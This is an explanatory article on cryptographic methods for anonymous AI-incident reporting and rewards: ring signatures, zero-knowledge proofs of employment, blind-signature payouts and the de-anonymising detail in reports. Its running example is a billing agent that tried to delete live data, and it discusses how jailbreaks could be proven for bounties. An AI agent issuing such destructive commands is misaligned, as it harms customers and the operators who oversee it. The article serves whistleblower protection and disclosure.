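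A commitment does not show that the reporter is an insider. Someone who had never worked at the company could invent the story of the billing agent, commit to it and later prove they wrote it. A commitment also gives the database's staff no more reason to believe the engineer while she is anonymous, which is when they have to decide whether to publish.

### Signing as one of 200

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes a way to leak information anonymously while showing that it comes from an authoritative source. In the paper's example, Bob, a cabinet minister, wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would reveal his name, but without a signature the journalist would have no reason to think the message came from the cabinet.

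Bob can use a ring signature, which proves that some member of a group signed without showing which one. He picks the group himself and needs only the other ministers' public keys, so he can include them without their permission or knowledge.

The engineer could form a ring from 200 of the company's technical staff. Each person's public key defines a function that anyone can compute forwards but only that person can reverse. In a simplified version, the functions' outputs must add up to a total that depends on the message. Suppose there are three members and the total is 50. She picks random inputs for her two colleagues, which give outputs of 12 and 31. Her output must then be 7, and she needs her secret key to find an input that gives 7. A reader can check that the outputs add up to 50, but can't tell which of the three reversed their function.

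Plain addition turns out to be insecure. Some RSA keys, a widely used type, have a function that cubes its input, and every whole number is the sum of nine cubes. A forger could therefore sign for a ring of nine such keys without knowing any of the secret ones. Rivest and colleagues instead pass the outputs through a chain of encryptions. To sign her report, the engineer's computer would:

1. Hash the report to get an encryption key, *k*.
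2. Pick a random starting value, *v*.
3. Pick a random input *x* for each of the 199 colleagues and compute the output *y* from that colleague's public key.
4. Find the one value of her own *y* that makes the chain end where it began: E*ₖ*(*y*₂₀₀ ⊕ E*ₖ*(*y*₁₉₉ ⊕ … E*ₖ*(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*) …)) = *v*. Here E*ₖ* means encryption with *k*, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits into one.
5. Use her secret key to find the *x* that gives this *y*.
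6. Attach the 200 public keys, *v* and the 200 values of *x* to the report.

To verify the signature, a journalist's computer hashes the report to get *k*, computes all 200 outputs from the public keys, and checks that a chain starting at *v* also ends at *v*. The signature contains 401 items, or about 107 kilobytes with 2,048-bit RSA keys. Signing takes little more work than an ordinary signature.

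Every set of values that closes the ring is equally likely no matter who signs, so even someone with unlimited computing power has only a 1 in 200 chance of picking the signer from the signature alone. But the signature doesn't protect the signer from what people know from other sources. The manager knows that five people opened the log, so his chance is still 1 in 5 if she put all five in the ring, or 1 in 4 if she left out one of the other four.

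The signature shows that one of 200 employees endorsed the report, but not that the signer saw the log or that the account is true.

### Claiming a ring signature

Rivest and his coauthors foresaw that Bob might want credit if he brought down the prime minister. He could generate his colleagues' inputs from a seed, a short secret number that a program expands into a long series of random-looking numbers. To prove later that he signed, he reveals the seed, which reproduces every input except his own. Using a seed weakens his protection somewhat, because an attacker with enough computing power could search for it.

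With a separate seed for each colleague, the engineer could also clear one of them. If the company dismissed the wrong person, she could anonymously publish that person's seed, which would prove that he hadn't signed. The manager would then have four suspects instead of five.

Bultel and Lafourcade developed a security model for ring signatures whose signers can identify themselves later, in *Unlinkable and Strongly Accountable Sanitizable Signatures from Verifiable Ring Signatures*. Park and Sealfon (2019) studied how signers can claim authorship more systematically in *It wasn't me! Repudiability and (Un)claimability of Ring Signatures*. One of their examples is a brewery employee whose employer let him publish new statistical methods only if he stayed anonymous (evidently William Gosset of Guinness, who wrote as "Student"). Another is an employee who exposes her company's unethical practices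 and comes forward once the industry has reformed. She might also need to prove authorship to defend herself if prosecutors later pursue the people involved.

Their claimable ring signature adds two algorithms to an ordinary one. Claim takes the signer's secret key, the signature and the ring, and produces a proof. VerClaim takes that proof, along with the ring, the signature and one member's public key, and returns yes or no. The scheme must meet three conditions:

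- An honest signer can produce a valid claim.
- Nobody else can claim her signature, even someone who chose the message and slipped faulty keys into the ring.
- Nobody can make a signature and attach a valid claim that pins it on a member who didn't sign.

A signer's unclaimed signatures must also stay anonymous after the signer claims others. The engineer could then claim one report and stay anonymous on a riskier one, which the bug hunter nightjar couldn't do with two reports under the same handle.

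The construction is similar to the sealed claim above. The engineer makes a ring signature, signs it with an ordinary key, hides the result in a commitment and attaches the commitment. To claim the report, she opens the commitment and shows the ordinary signature. The commitment has to contain her signature, not just her public key, because a malicious colleague could otherwise put her public key in it and later make her look like the author.

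Her computer derives the random number from her secret key and can derive it again years later, so she doesn't have to store it. The method works with any ring signature scheme and adds very little overhead.

### Proving innocence, or proving nothing

A ring member who did not sign a message may want to prove that. Park and Sealfon imagine an election in which a troublemaker, Eve, publishes a confession to terrorism and money laundering, signed by "Alice or Eve or Alice's campaign chairman". An ordinary ring signature may give Alice no way to prove that she did not sign it.

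A repudiable ring signature lets Alice prove that she didn't sign. The signature contains values that only the signer's secret key could have produced. Alice proves that her own key would have produced different values, without revealing those values. The real signer can't produce such a proof.

An unclaimable ring signature prevents the signer from proving later that she signed. Normally she could save the random choices her computer made while signing and reveal them as proof. In this scheme, any member can compute a fake set of choices that would have produced the same signature with their own key, so revealing hers doesn't prove that she signed. Park and Sealfon show that innocent members can't prove that they didn't sign, either. If the other 199 could, their proofs together would identify her as the signer.

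David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. In these schemes, a manager sets up the group, gives members their keys and can reveal who signed.

| Scheme | Can the signer prove she signed? | Can a colleague prove he didn't? | Who else could identify her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring signature | If she prepared a seed | If she reveals the seed for his part | Nobody, unless she used a seed and someone finds it |
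| Claimable | Yes | Not guaranteed | Anyone who gets her secret key |
| Repudiable | Not guaranteed | Yes | Her colleagues, by elimination |
| Unclaimable | No | No | Nobody, even with all 200 secret keys |
| Group signature | With the manager's help | With the manager's help | The manager |

A group signature would be useless to the engineer if her employer managed the group, because the manager can identify the signer. An independent manager, such as a professional association, could confirm her authorship years later even if she had lost her receipt. But a court could order the association to name her, just as it could order a confidential recipient to. An accountable ring signature is a related scheme that lets the signer choose who can identify her. The engineer could give that power to her own lawyer, which would put her in much the same position as an anonymous SEC tipster.

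### When someone else demands the proof

Any proof of authorship that would convince a future employer would also convince the reporter's current one. The company could order everyone in the ring to run Claim on the report in front of a witness, or to hand over their secret keys. A court might demand the same in a lawsuit.

Park and Sealfon's claimable scheme lets the signer make a claim with only her secret key. This is convenient, but it also lets anyone else who has the key test whether she signed. An attacker with the secret keys of 198 of the 200 members couldn't tell which of the remaining two wrote the report, but a company that had issued all 200 keys and kept copies could identify the author immediately.

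A random number that she stores separately is easier to lose but safer if someone pressures her to reveal it. She can destroy it, and then nobody can open the commitment. She can also say she never kept it, which is hard to disprove. But destroying it would end her chance of credit, and could be a crime if a court had already asked for it.

An unclaimable signature would let the engineer say truthfully that the signature can't prove who made it. However, as Park and Sealfon point out, a signer can still make authorship provable by putting the hash of a secret in the message. If her report ends with *c*, her manager can see that somebody may be able to open it, whatever kind of signature she used. A reporting form could add a random value of the same length to every report whose author doesn't want credit, so that an employer couldn't tell from the report whether a proof existed.

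Repudiable signatures expose the reporter in another way, because they let her innocent colleagues clear themselves. The manager could invite the five people who opened the log to prove that they didn't sign. Each innocent person has a good reason to accept, and each acceptance makes a refusal look worse. Once three have cleared themselves, the engineer is one of two suspects, and after the fourth she is the only one. The other 195 members of the ring don't help her, because the manager never suspected them.

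Lin and Wang consider repudiation necessary in some situations, and Eve's false confession is a fair example. For safety reports from inside one company, repudiation would probably do more harm than good, because an innocent employee loses little by being one of 200 possible authors of an accurate report.

### Where the keys would come from

To make her ring, the engineer needs public keys that outsiders can match to 200 real employees. *SoK*, by Chator, Green and Tiwari, describes extensive research on ring and group signatures, but few workplaces have a public list of their employees' keys.

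The developer of ZebraSign, a Mac app for ring signatures, describes this problem in *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*. ZebraSign keys had no other use, so people's main reason to join would have been to help strangers stay anonymous. The developer now prefers Nostr, a social network with a few thousand users who control their own keys. A tool called Nostringer can already make ring signatures with those keys, although nobody has formally audited its security. The developer demonstrated it by posting a message that provably came from either the developer or Edward Snowden.

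The developer doesn't expect OpenAI and Anthropic employees to join Nostr and make themselves available for such rings. A reader suggested using the keys in Signal, a messaging app that many of these employees may already have. But a journalist would need to collect many employees' Signal contacts, confirm that each one worked at the company, and use special software, because the ordinary app doesn't show the keys.

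An employer could issue keys to all its staff, but it might keep copies. Staff could instead make their own keys and register the public ones with an independent body. They would have to do this long before anyone had something to report, since a sudden request for keys would draw attention.

### Proof of employment from an email or a login

Several projects avoid the problem by using something employees already have, a work email account. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) began working with the whistleblower group Psst in 2025, according to ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows*. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes three ways for a worker to show where she works:

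- She receives a unique code disguised as a grocery list and sends it from her work address. The company's mail server automatically adds a signature under DKIM, a standard for detecting forged email. A verification server checks the signature and the list.
- A browser extension confirms that her LinkedIn account lists a verified work address, without collecting her name.
- A server checks that she is connecting from the company's network, while the connection appears to go somewhere else.

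The grocery list would look harmless to a colleague, but the company's mail system may keep a copy and the address she sent it to. The verification server also receives an email from her, which would normally show her address.

She could hide the address with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Companies publish their DKIM keys in the internet's directory of domain names, so anyone can check a signature. ZK Email's *DKIM Verification* explains how to do this check inside a zero-knowledge proof. The engineer could then prove that she had an email validly signed by her company without showing it to anyone.

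StealthNote, an app for anonymous posts about employers, uses Google logins instead. Lisa A. (2025) explains in *StealthNote* that a user signs in with her work account and Google returns a signed token containing her name, her email address and the company's domain. The app also has Google include a hash of her message in the token. Her browser then produces a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed a token with this domain and this hash. Her name and email address stay on her device, and readers can check the proof themselves.

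Guo and Chung (2023) built a "proof of organization" in *Nozee*. Fischietto's *How It Works* applies the idea to whistleblowing, with a proof that reveals only the company's domain and a hash of the report.

This gives the engineer a clear advantage over a ring signature. Anyone with a company account could have produced the proof, so she is hidden among all 2,000 employees, and none of them needs a special key. But the method works only if the company uses Google accounts. Google also signs a token that contains both her address and the hash, so it could identify her if it kept a record. The company's account administrator may be able to see that she signed in to StealthNote, which could be enough for a manager with five suspects to identify her.

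A proof of employment alone doesn't let her claim the report later. But if she adds *c* to the text before signing in, the hash in the token also covers *c*. Readers would know at once that an employee had endorsed the report, and a year later she could open *c* to show that she wrote it. She would then have both kinds of proof without a ring, though, as before, her employer could demand that she open *c*.

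### Lost keys, stolen keys and rival claims

If the engineer loses the random number, which nobody can replace, she can't open a sealed claim. With Park and Sealfon's scheme she has to keep only her secret key, but she would lose that too if it were on a laptop she returned when she left the company. A backup solves this problem, but a thief could steal the backup.

A thief who found the reporter's random number and original text could identify her by testing the staff's public keys against *c*. He couldn't take the credit, because the commitment contains her key. If he stole her secret key as well, he could claim authorship in her name before she was ready. He could also sign new reports that appeared to come from her, and she would have to persuade people that the theft happened before the date on those reports.

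Two people can also make rival claims that are both mathematically valid. Another member of the ring could copy the published report, make a new ring signature on it and use that signature to claim authorship. A time stamp on the original settles the dispute, unless the rival saw a draft and committed to it first. The engineer should therefore get her time stamp before showing the text to anyone. If she wrote it with a colleague, they could put both their keys in one commitment, so that neither could later claim to be the only author.

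When two people find the same flaw independently, the time stamps on their commitments show who committed first. That person may not have been the first to notice the flaw, since the other may have spent a month checking the finding before writing anything down.

### Keys that fail before the claim

If a reporter waits ten years, her keys may no longer be secure. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve keys, which many newer systems use. In an October 2026 post, Aztec Network, the company that develops the programming language used for StealthNote's proofs, wrote that nobody has a reliable date for this.

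The original ring signature would still hide its signer if someone broke the members' keys, because its anonymity doesn't depend on the strength of the keys. But anyone who broke a member's key could forge new signatures for the ring, so an old signature would be convincing only with a time stamp from before the break.

Step 5 of the sealed claim would also lose its value, since other people could then sign the employer's phrase with the engineer's key. She could still rely on the random number, but only until she revealed it to someone. Park and Sealfon's scheme is better in this respect because it puts her ordinary signature inside the commitment at the start, so a time stamp on the whole report shows that she signed while her key was still secure. The commitment can use hash functions, which quantum computers threaten much less.

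Replacements for today's keys exist but have had less testing. Park and Sealfon built their unclaimable scheme on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers, and their method for adding claims would also work with a lattice-based ring signature. *Comprehensive Deniability Analysis of Signal Handshake Protocols*, by Katsumata, Niot and colleagues, uses post-quantum ring signatures for another purpose, letting people deny that they took part in a conversation. New schemes can fail early. Aztec Network's post mentions an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, that ended its candidacy for adoption as a standard.

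Proofs of employment from email could expire for a different reason. Specter, Park and Green point out in *KeyForge* that DKIM lets anyone who steals an email prove that it is genuine. They propose signatures that become forgeable after a while, so that old stolen emails could no longer be proved genuine. If the engineer's company adopted such a system, her proof of employment would remain valid only if she had obtained a time stamp for it before the email's signature became forgeable.

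## Paying a reward without learning who receives it

A sealed claim can show that the engineer wrote the report, but it doesn't get her paid, and most payers want a name. Bug bounty platforms check identities, and the SEC learns a tipster's name before it pays an award. Crime Stoppers programmes, which reward tips about crimes, pay without asking for a name.

### Cash for a numbered tip

Crimestoppers' *Rewards for information* describes the British version. A caller asks for a reward code when she first phones. Eight weeks later she calls back and quotes the code, and staff ask the police what came of her tip. After another eight weeks she calls to hear the amount, which can be up to £1,000 if the police have charged someone. She chooses a bank branch and a date, then collects the cash there by quoting her code, without signing anything or showing identification.

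American programmes work in much the same way. Crime Stoppers of Houston pays up to $5,000 and can identify a tipster only by the code. In New Jersey, the tipster has to tell the bank both the tip number and the exact amount, according to New Jersey 101.5's *When crime pays*, so someone who found only the number couldn't collect. In Champaign, Illinois, a board meets every month to set rewards based on how helpful the information was and how serious the crime was, according to the City of Champaign's *Champaign County Crime Stoppers*.

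Winnipeg's Crime Stoppers programme received over 123,000 tips in its first 40 years, according to Winnipeg Police Service's *Winnipeg Crime Stoppers* (2024). Rewards are usually small. The New Jersey programme paid $20,000 over 15 years for information that led to 91 arrests, or about $220 an arrest. A busier programme paid about $130,000 in a year, with rewards from $25 for a graffiti arrest to $1,000 for a homicide arrest, according to WINK News' *how crime stoppers really keeps tipsters anonymous* (2015).

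According to Nova Scotia Crime Stoppers' *Anonymity Guaranteed*, a tipster who has had full legal advice can also give up her anonymity later by waiving the privilege that protects her identity.

The engineer could use such a scheme if an AI database offered one, but the code connects the payment to her report, so staff would know when and where the report's author would collect the money. A dishonest staff member could tell her company, which could send someone to watch the bank. Cash is also awkward for rewards as large as the $25,000 that some AI companies offer for a jailbreak.

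### A voucher the payer cannot recognise

In the early 1980s David Chaum invented the blind signature, which lets a payer sign a voucher without seeing it. When the voucher comes back, the payer can verify its signature but can't tell when it signed the voucher or for whom.

Suppose the database publishes two numbers, *n* = 55 and *e* = 3, and keeps a third, *d* = 27, secret. Every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 55.

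1. The engineer picks a voucher number, *m* = 8, and a blinding number, *r* = 2. She computes *m* × *r*³ = 8 × 8 = 64, which leaves 9.
2. She sends 9 with her anonymous report.
3. The database decides that the report deserves a reward. It computes 9²⁷, which leaves 4, and puts 4 in her mailbox.
4. She divides by her blinding number and gets 4 ÷ 2 = 2. This is the signature on her voucher.
5. Months later she presents the voucher, 8, and the signature, 2. Anyone can check that 2³ = 8.

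The database has handled only 9 and 4, and neither number is on the voucher. The 9 could have come from other vouchers. For instance, someone with voucher 37 and blinding number 3 would have sent 37 × 27 = 999, which also leaves 9.

With numbers this small, anyone could factor *n* (55 = 5 × 11), use the factors to compute the secret *d*, and forge vouchers. A real *n* has at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen number of that size with today's computers. A forger could also work backwards by choosing 2 as the signature and cubing it to get voucher 8. Real systems prevent this by signing a one-way hash of the voucher number instead of the number itself.

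The engineer could still copy her voucher and try to redeem it twice. *PrePaMS* (Meißner, Kargl and colleagues, 2025) summarises Chaum's scheme, in which the bank keeps a list of spent coins and checks each new coin against it. The first person to present a voucher gets the money, so the engineer loses it if a thief copies her voucher and redeems it first.

Because the payer can't read what it signs, it needs a separate signing key for each voucher value. It should offer only a few values, such as $1,000 and $5,000. If only one report earned $7,350, a voucher for that amount would identify the report. Seven $1,000 vouchers would be better, as long as the reporter didn't redeem them all on the same day.

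She also has to wait before redeeming her voucher. If the database signs one $1,000 voucher on Monday and somebody redeems one on Tuesday, its operators can guess whose it is. If she waits until 40 are outstanding, the one she redeems could be any of the 40. A new reporting system that pays three rewards a year would need over a decade to hide her among 40 people, whatever cryptography it uses.

### PrePaMS, a system for paying study participants

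A plain voucher works like cash, so its owner can sell it. Universities have had this problem with psychology students, who often have to take part in a certain number of studies to earn course credit. Some departments gave out stickers, which kept students' participation private, but students could sell them to each other. Software that replaced the stickers records who took part in which study, and a study's conditions for taking part can reveal that a participant has a particular illness.

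PrePaMS keeps the privacy that the stickers give and also ties each reward to one person. Organisers run the studies, participants take part in them, and a service, such as the university's accounting department, registers and pays the participants. Meißner and colleagues assume that the service and the organisers will work together to identify participants, and prove that working together doesn't help them do so.

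The system uses an anonymous credential, a certificate that lets its holder prove a fact without giving a name. Rosenberg (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, compares credentials to library cards. The library asks for identification and an address before it issues a card, but the card itself doesn't carry them. In PrePaMS a student goes through these steps:

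1. She registers under her real name. Her device makes a secret key, and the service blindly signs the key together with facts about her, such as her age. The result is her credential.
2. She picks a study. Her device proves in zero knowledge that she meets its conditions, which may include an age range, having taken part in an earlier study, or not having done so.
3. Her device also computes a tag from her key and the study. If she tried to join the same study twice, the tag would be the same and the organiser would reject her. Her tags for different studies look unrelated.
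4. She sends the organiser a blinded coin that contains her username and a serial number. Once she has taken part, the organiser signs the coin, which fixes its value, and the signed coin goes on a public list.
5. To get paid, she gives the service her name, the amount she wants and the serial numbers of her coins. She proves that the coins are genuine, carry her name and are worth at least that amount. The service checks that nobody has used the serial numbers before and pays her by ordinary means.

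The service learns who the participant is and how much it is paying her, but not which studies she took part in. Her device also adds zero-value coins to bring the total to a fixed number, ten in the tests, so the service can't tell how many studies she took part in.

Meißner and colleagues tested a prototype with 1,000 participants, 1,000 participations and 100 payouts. The average times were:

| Step | On the participant's device | On the service's computer |
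|---|---|---|
| Registering | 0.07 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Joining a study | 0.6 seconds (at most 4.1) | 0.03 seconds to issue the reward |
| Getting paid | 8.4 seconds (14.8 on a phone) | 1.4 seconds |

These times would be no obstacle for someone who claims a reward once a year, but other limits matter more. Participants need to connect through Tor or something similar. The prototype runs in a web browser, so a dishonest service could send a participant altered code that leaks her key. PrePaMS doesn't protect what participants write in a study or stop them from entering nonsense. A participant also has to trust the organiser to sign the coin. If it refuses, she can complain to the service, but only by giving up some of her privacy.

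### From studies to AI reports

An AI database could act as the organiser, and an independent accounting firm could act as the service. The engineer would send a blinded coin with her report, and the database would sign the coin after checking the report. Each coin contains its owner's username, so only the owner could cash it.

PrePaMS suits studies better than incident reports, because a study's organiser announces the reward in advance, while the people running a database can't value a report until they have read it. Rewards would therefore vary, and an unusual amount could identify the report. PrePaMS lets participants withdraw less than their coins are worth, but they lose the difference. The engineer could hide a $7,350 reward by withdrawing $7,000 and giving up the other $350.

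Registration can also expose reporters, because if only people with something to report signed up, anyone who saw the list of registered users would know whom to suspect. A professional association could avoid this by giving every member a credential. A ring signature similarly needs colleagues who already have keys.

The credential could also help her claim credit. If the public list included a hash of each report beside its tag, she could later prove that her key had produced the tag beside her report's hash. But anyone who obtained her key could compute the same tag and find every report that earned her a reward. The prototype can derive the key from a password, so she needn't store it in a file that a search might find, but someone could still pressure her to reveal the password.

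### Tax, sanctions and staff

If a stranger collects the money with a code, a company can't follow tax and sanctions rules or keep its own staff from claiming bounties. Crime Stoppers of Houston tells tipsters that they don't have to report the money to anyone, but a company would be unwise to assume the same is true of a $25,000 bounty.

These rules require the payer to know who the person is, but the payer can meet them without seeing the report. The accounting firm could check the engineer's passport, compare her name with a sanctions list and record the payment for the tax office. The database would hold the report but not her name. If a court ordered both to open their files, it would get a list of people and a list of reports, and could match them only by dates and amounts.

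Insider fraud is harder to prevent. The accounting firm could see that the engineer worked for an AI company but not that her report was about that company. The database could require every reporter to prove, using the employer's name in her credential, that she didn't work for the developer concerned. Like today's identity checks, that wouldn't stop an employee from reporting through a friend, and it would exclude the engineer, who did nothing wrong. An independent fund could pay insiders, but it would have to judge from the report whether the reporter might have caused the flaw.

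The separation has two drawbacks. If the database's staff discover after the payout that a report was invented, nobody can work out who should return the money, so they should finish checking the report before they sign the coin. The accounting firm also learns that the engineer has earned a reward for some report. If she is the only person from her company on the firm's list, a leak of the list might be enough for her manager to identify her as the reporter. If the firm used the same system to pay for surveys and ordinary bug reports, the list would include more people and being on it would be less suspicious.

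### A reputation without a name

Rewards attract spam, which bounty platforms now deal with partly by checking passports and favouring people with a good record. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also gives an anonymous user a record, but stores it on her own device. The server holds only a cryptographic commitment to the record, which prevents the server from reading it and the user from secretly changing it.

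If the database used this system, the reporter's device would send two tickets with each report, one for changing her score and one for banning her. It would also prove that her score was high enough, that she hadn't exceeded her daily limit and that she had recently checked for used tickets. If staff found that the report was junk, they would publish the report's score ticket with an encrypted instruction, such as "−3". Her device would have to find the ticket and lower her score before it could produce another valid proof. Staff could raise her score in the same way, and they wouldn't learn which other reports were hers.

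In an example by Shih and colleagues, users with a score above 10 can post ten times a day, and everyone else can post once. A limit of one report a day would have held the two people who sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in a year to 730 between them. The engineer has only one report to send, so the limit wouldn't affect her. The bug hunter nightjar would benefit more from the scheme, because she could report a risky flaw without giving up her good record or linking the report to her handle.

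A user's desktop computer took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prove that she was allowed to post, and about 0.5 to 1 second to process one ticket. The server checked each proof in 2.8 milliseconds and could handle 268 requests a second. Wikipedia, which Shih and colleagues used as a test case, receives about 18 edits a second. A flaw database would receive far fewer reports, so the computing load would hardly matter.

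But a spammer who can open a new account after each ban can ignore the score, so the system still needs a way to limit each person to one account. Rosenberg's dissertation includes a method for making an anonymous credential from an existing passport without help from the government that issued it. In a test, a user could prove in less than 150 milliseconds that she was old enough to watch a video. A database could use a similar proof to accept one account per passport without learning the name in it.

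The tickets create a more serious problem for insiders. The reporter's device has to store each ticket until it expires, so it contains a list of her recent reports. Shih and colleagues warn that anyone who seizes the device or subpoenas its data can identify her posts, and that this may rule out the system for extremely sensitive uses. In their Wikipedia example, the tickets expire after 24 hours, which is enough because editors make 90% of reversals within five hours. Staff might need weeks to check an AI report, and the engineer's device would hold evidence against her all that time, so she might do better with a mailbox that doesn't require a reputation.

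### Proving a flaw before revealing it

Someone who finds a flaw also has to trust the company to pay after reading the report. Augot points out in *Zero-knowledge proofs of software vulnerabilities* that a finder who discloses an attack may get nothing unless she makes it public, which would endanger the software's users. She could instead prove that she has a working attack and reveal it only when she is paid.

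Augot explains the method with a chess program that takes a public board position and a secret move. The program plays the move and stops with an error unless the move gives checkmate. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs the program and produces a proof that it finished without an error. Anyone who checks the proof learns that the position allows checkmate in one move, but not which move it is. To prove that software has a flaw, the finder replaces the board position with the software and the move with her attack.

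DARPA (2021), the US defence research agency, describes how the security company Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing its method. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) suggests a similar approach to bounties for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. The finder would publish the state of the accounts before and after the attack but keep the transactions secret.

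In March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). Google kept the design of the attack secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. The proof showed that a key part of the attack had given the right answer on 9,024 random inputs while staying within a set number of operations.

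Within weeks, Trail of Bits had made a false proof that Google's checking software accepted. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that errors in Google's program let a design with about six million of the most resource-intensive operations pass as having none. Google fixed the program, and its scientific result still stands. The virtual machines can have errors too, and *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in them, all now patched. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes how a bug in the proof software used by the Payy payment system allowed a forged withdrawal that cost Payy around $1.9 million that September. A company would therefore be rash to pay a large bounty based on a proof alone.

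Google's secret lasted about two months before a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published a design that needed similar computing resources. Gidney, who worked on the Google design, had expected this and now favours open publication (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026). He argues that proving a solution exists while keeping it secret draws attention to the problem, helps rivals by confirming that it can be solved, and lets criminals identify whom to threaten for the solution. Anonymity would protect a finder from such threats but wouldn't prevent the other two effects. If she proved that a universal jailbreak existed for a popular model, many people would start looking for it.

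### Payment on disclosure

Meißner and colleagues outline a way to exchange a study response for a reward, and the same method could work for reports. The reporter splits her report into chunks, encrypts each one and sends them all. The payer picks a chunk at random, and she decrypts it for the payer. If it looks genuine, they make an exchange in which she can't spend the reward without revealing the keys to the remaining chunks.

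This works better for a long questionnaire than for a jailbreak, whose value may lie in one paragraph. If that paragraph is one of 20 chunks, a cheat who fills it with nonsense escapes detection 19 times out of 20, and an honest reporter has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the prompt away before she is paid. If she could make a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file contained a working attack, it would solve both problems.

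The payer may also want to know that nobody else has reported the flaw. *ExTRUST* (2023), a design for governments that stockpile vulnerabilities, compares hashed descriptions of flaws to find matches. It suggests that a bounty program could use the same method to pay the first finder before she reveals anything. Each flaw would need a standard description, and agreeing on one is as hard for jailbreaks as for sealed reports about AI failures.

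### The difficulty with jailbreaks

To prove a jailbreak this way, the finder would run the model inside the virtual machine, along with a test of whether the answer broke the rules, and keep the prompt secret. She can't do this with a closed model, because only the developer has a copy. She could in principle do it with an open model, but the virtual machine has to prove every step of the calculation. That takes a lot of computation even for small programs, and a large language model does billions of calculations for each word.

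For a closed model, she would need someone else to vouch for her record of the conversation. The developer could sign every answer together with the prompt and the model's version. She could then prove, without showing the prompt, that she held a signed record of a forbidden answer. That might convince an outside payer, but the developer could still search its logs for the conversation and find her account.

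A single record is also weak evidence of how reliable the jailbreak is, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt works 1% of the time and she tries it 100 times, it has a 63% chance of working at least once, and she could show only the success. OpenAI's rule, for example, requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. To meet a rule like that, she would need signed records with numbered attempts, so that she couldn't leave out the failures. The developer might also change the model before anyone checked her claim.

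A neutral tester with access to the model could do the job more simply. The payer would put the reward in escrow, and the tester would run the reporter's prompt 20 times and release the money if it worked at least ten times. The reporter would have to trust the tester with her prompt, but she wouldn't have to reveal her name.

The engineer has nothing to give such a tester, because she can't repeat what happened that night. A signed log might show that the agent sent the command, but her company would control both the log and the key. A fund that wanted to reward her would have to wait, as Crime Stoppers does, to see whether her information led to anything, such as another developer finding the same fault in its own agent.

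## How the content of a report can reveal its author

An anonymous mailbox or a ring signature hides who sent a report but doesn't change the text. The engineer's manager can read the published report and may recognise her from facts that few people knew, account details in an attached log, her writing style, or the date the report appeared.

### From 2,000 employees to two

Suppose her company has 2,000 employees, of whom 40 work on the billing agent. Six of the 40 had access to the record of the run in which the agent tried to delete the live data, and five of them opened it. Two people were on shift that night. Each detail she includes leaves fewer possible authors:

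| Detail in the report | Possible authors | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's name | 2,000 | Whom to question |
| The billing agent | 40 | Which customers may be at risk |
| The exact command and the expired password | 6 | Why the deletion failed |
| What she saw on her screen during the shift | 2 | How quickly anyone noticed |

She can leave out the last detail without losing much. The expired password is harder to omit, because without it readers might assume that a safeguard had stopped the command. She could write that the command failed for a reason unrelated to any safeguard. This keeps the lesson without mentioning the expired password, which only six people could have known about.

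This kind of editing protects her only from readers who don't recognise the event. Once her manager realises which night the report describes, he can look up who opened the log. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) uses the term "epistemic non-anonymizability" for the risk that a report identifies its author because so few people had the information. To hide from her manager, she would have to describe something that could have happened at many companies, such as an agent with access to live records attempting a destructive command. Other developers could still act on that warning, but nobody could investigate the incident.

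Removing names from a report may not do much to hide its author. In an example by Staufer and colleagues, an employee sees her manager pour a toxin into a sink. One version of her report gives his name, the date and the room. Another names nobody but mentions "our group meeting", which reveals that she is one of the five people in his group. If she adds that he did it after the meeting, when only she had stayed behind, she identifies herself. The company could confirm who was there from its key-card records.

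### What a log or prompt gives away

Investigators want logs because an agent's mistake may build up over many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an agent should record. The list includes the agent's messages, reasoning, memory and tool use, and the identity under which it made each tool call. These records help an investigator tell a faulty tool from a hijacked agent, but they may also contain account names, session numbers and exact times that could identify the reporter.

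Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as those of how staff approved a change or escalated a problem. In the engineer's case, those records might show who objected when the manager closed the ticket.

Deleting the account names from a log isn't enough to protect the reporter if the employer has the original. *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?* by NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, describes a simple attack that matches an edited document to its source by searching the originals for the one that shares the most words and phrases with it. NAV considers this attack very unlikely in most cases because outsiders seldom have the originals, but the engineer's company does have them. A few unusual lines of output would be enough to find the run that produced the log, and the access records would then show who had opened or copied the log.

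Even short prompts can identify the person who typed them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with AI models, hid who had written the most recent quarter of them, and tried to match those to earlier conversations. In a set of conversations with coding agents, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of about 30 known users. In a larger set of general chats, they did so for up to about 10% of 500 to 1,500 known users. In both sets, they wrongly matched no more than 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file.

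The typical conversation contained only about 50 words of the user's own text, so being short doesn't by itself make a report safe. But the developers had an average of 27 conversations each, and the attack needed to link only one of them. An engineer who sends a single report gives such an attack only one chance to succeed.

### Language models as investigators

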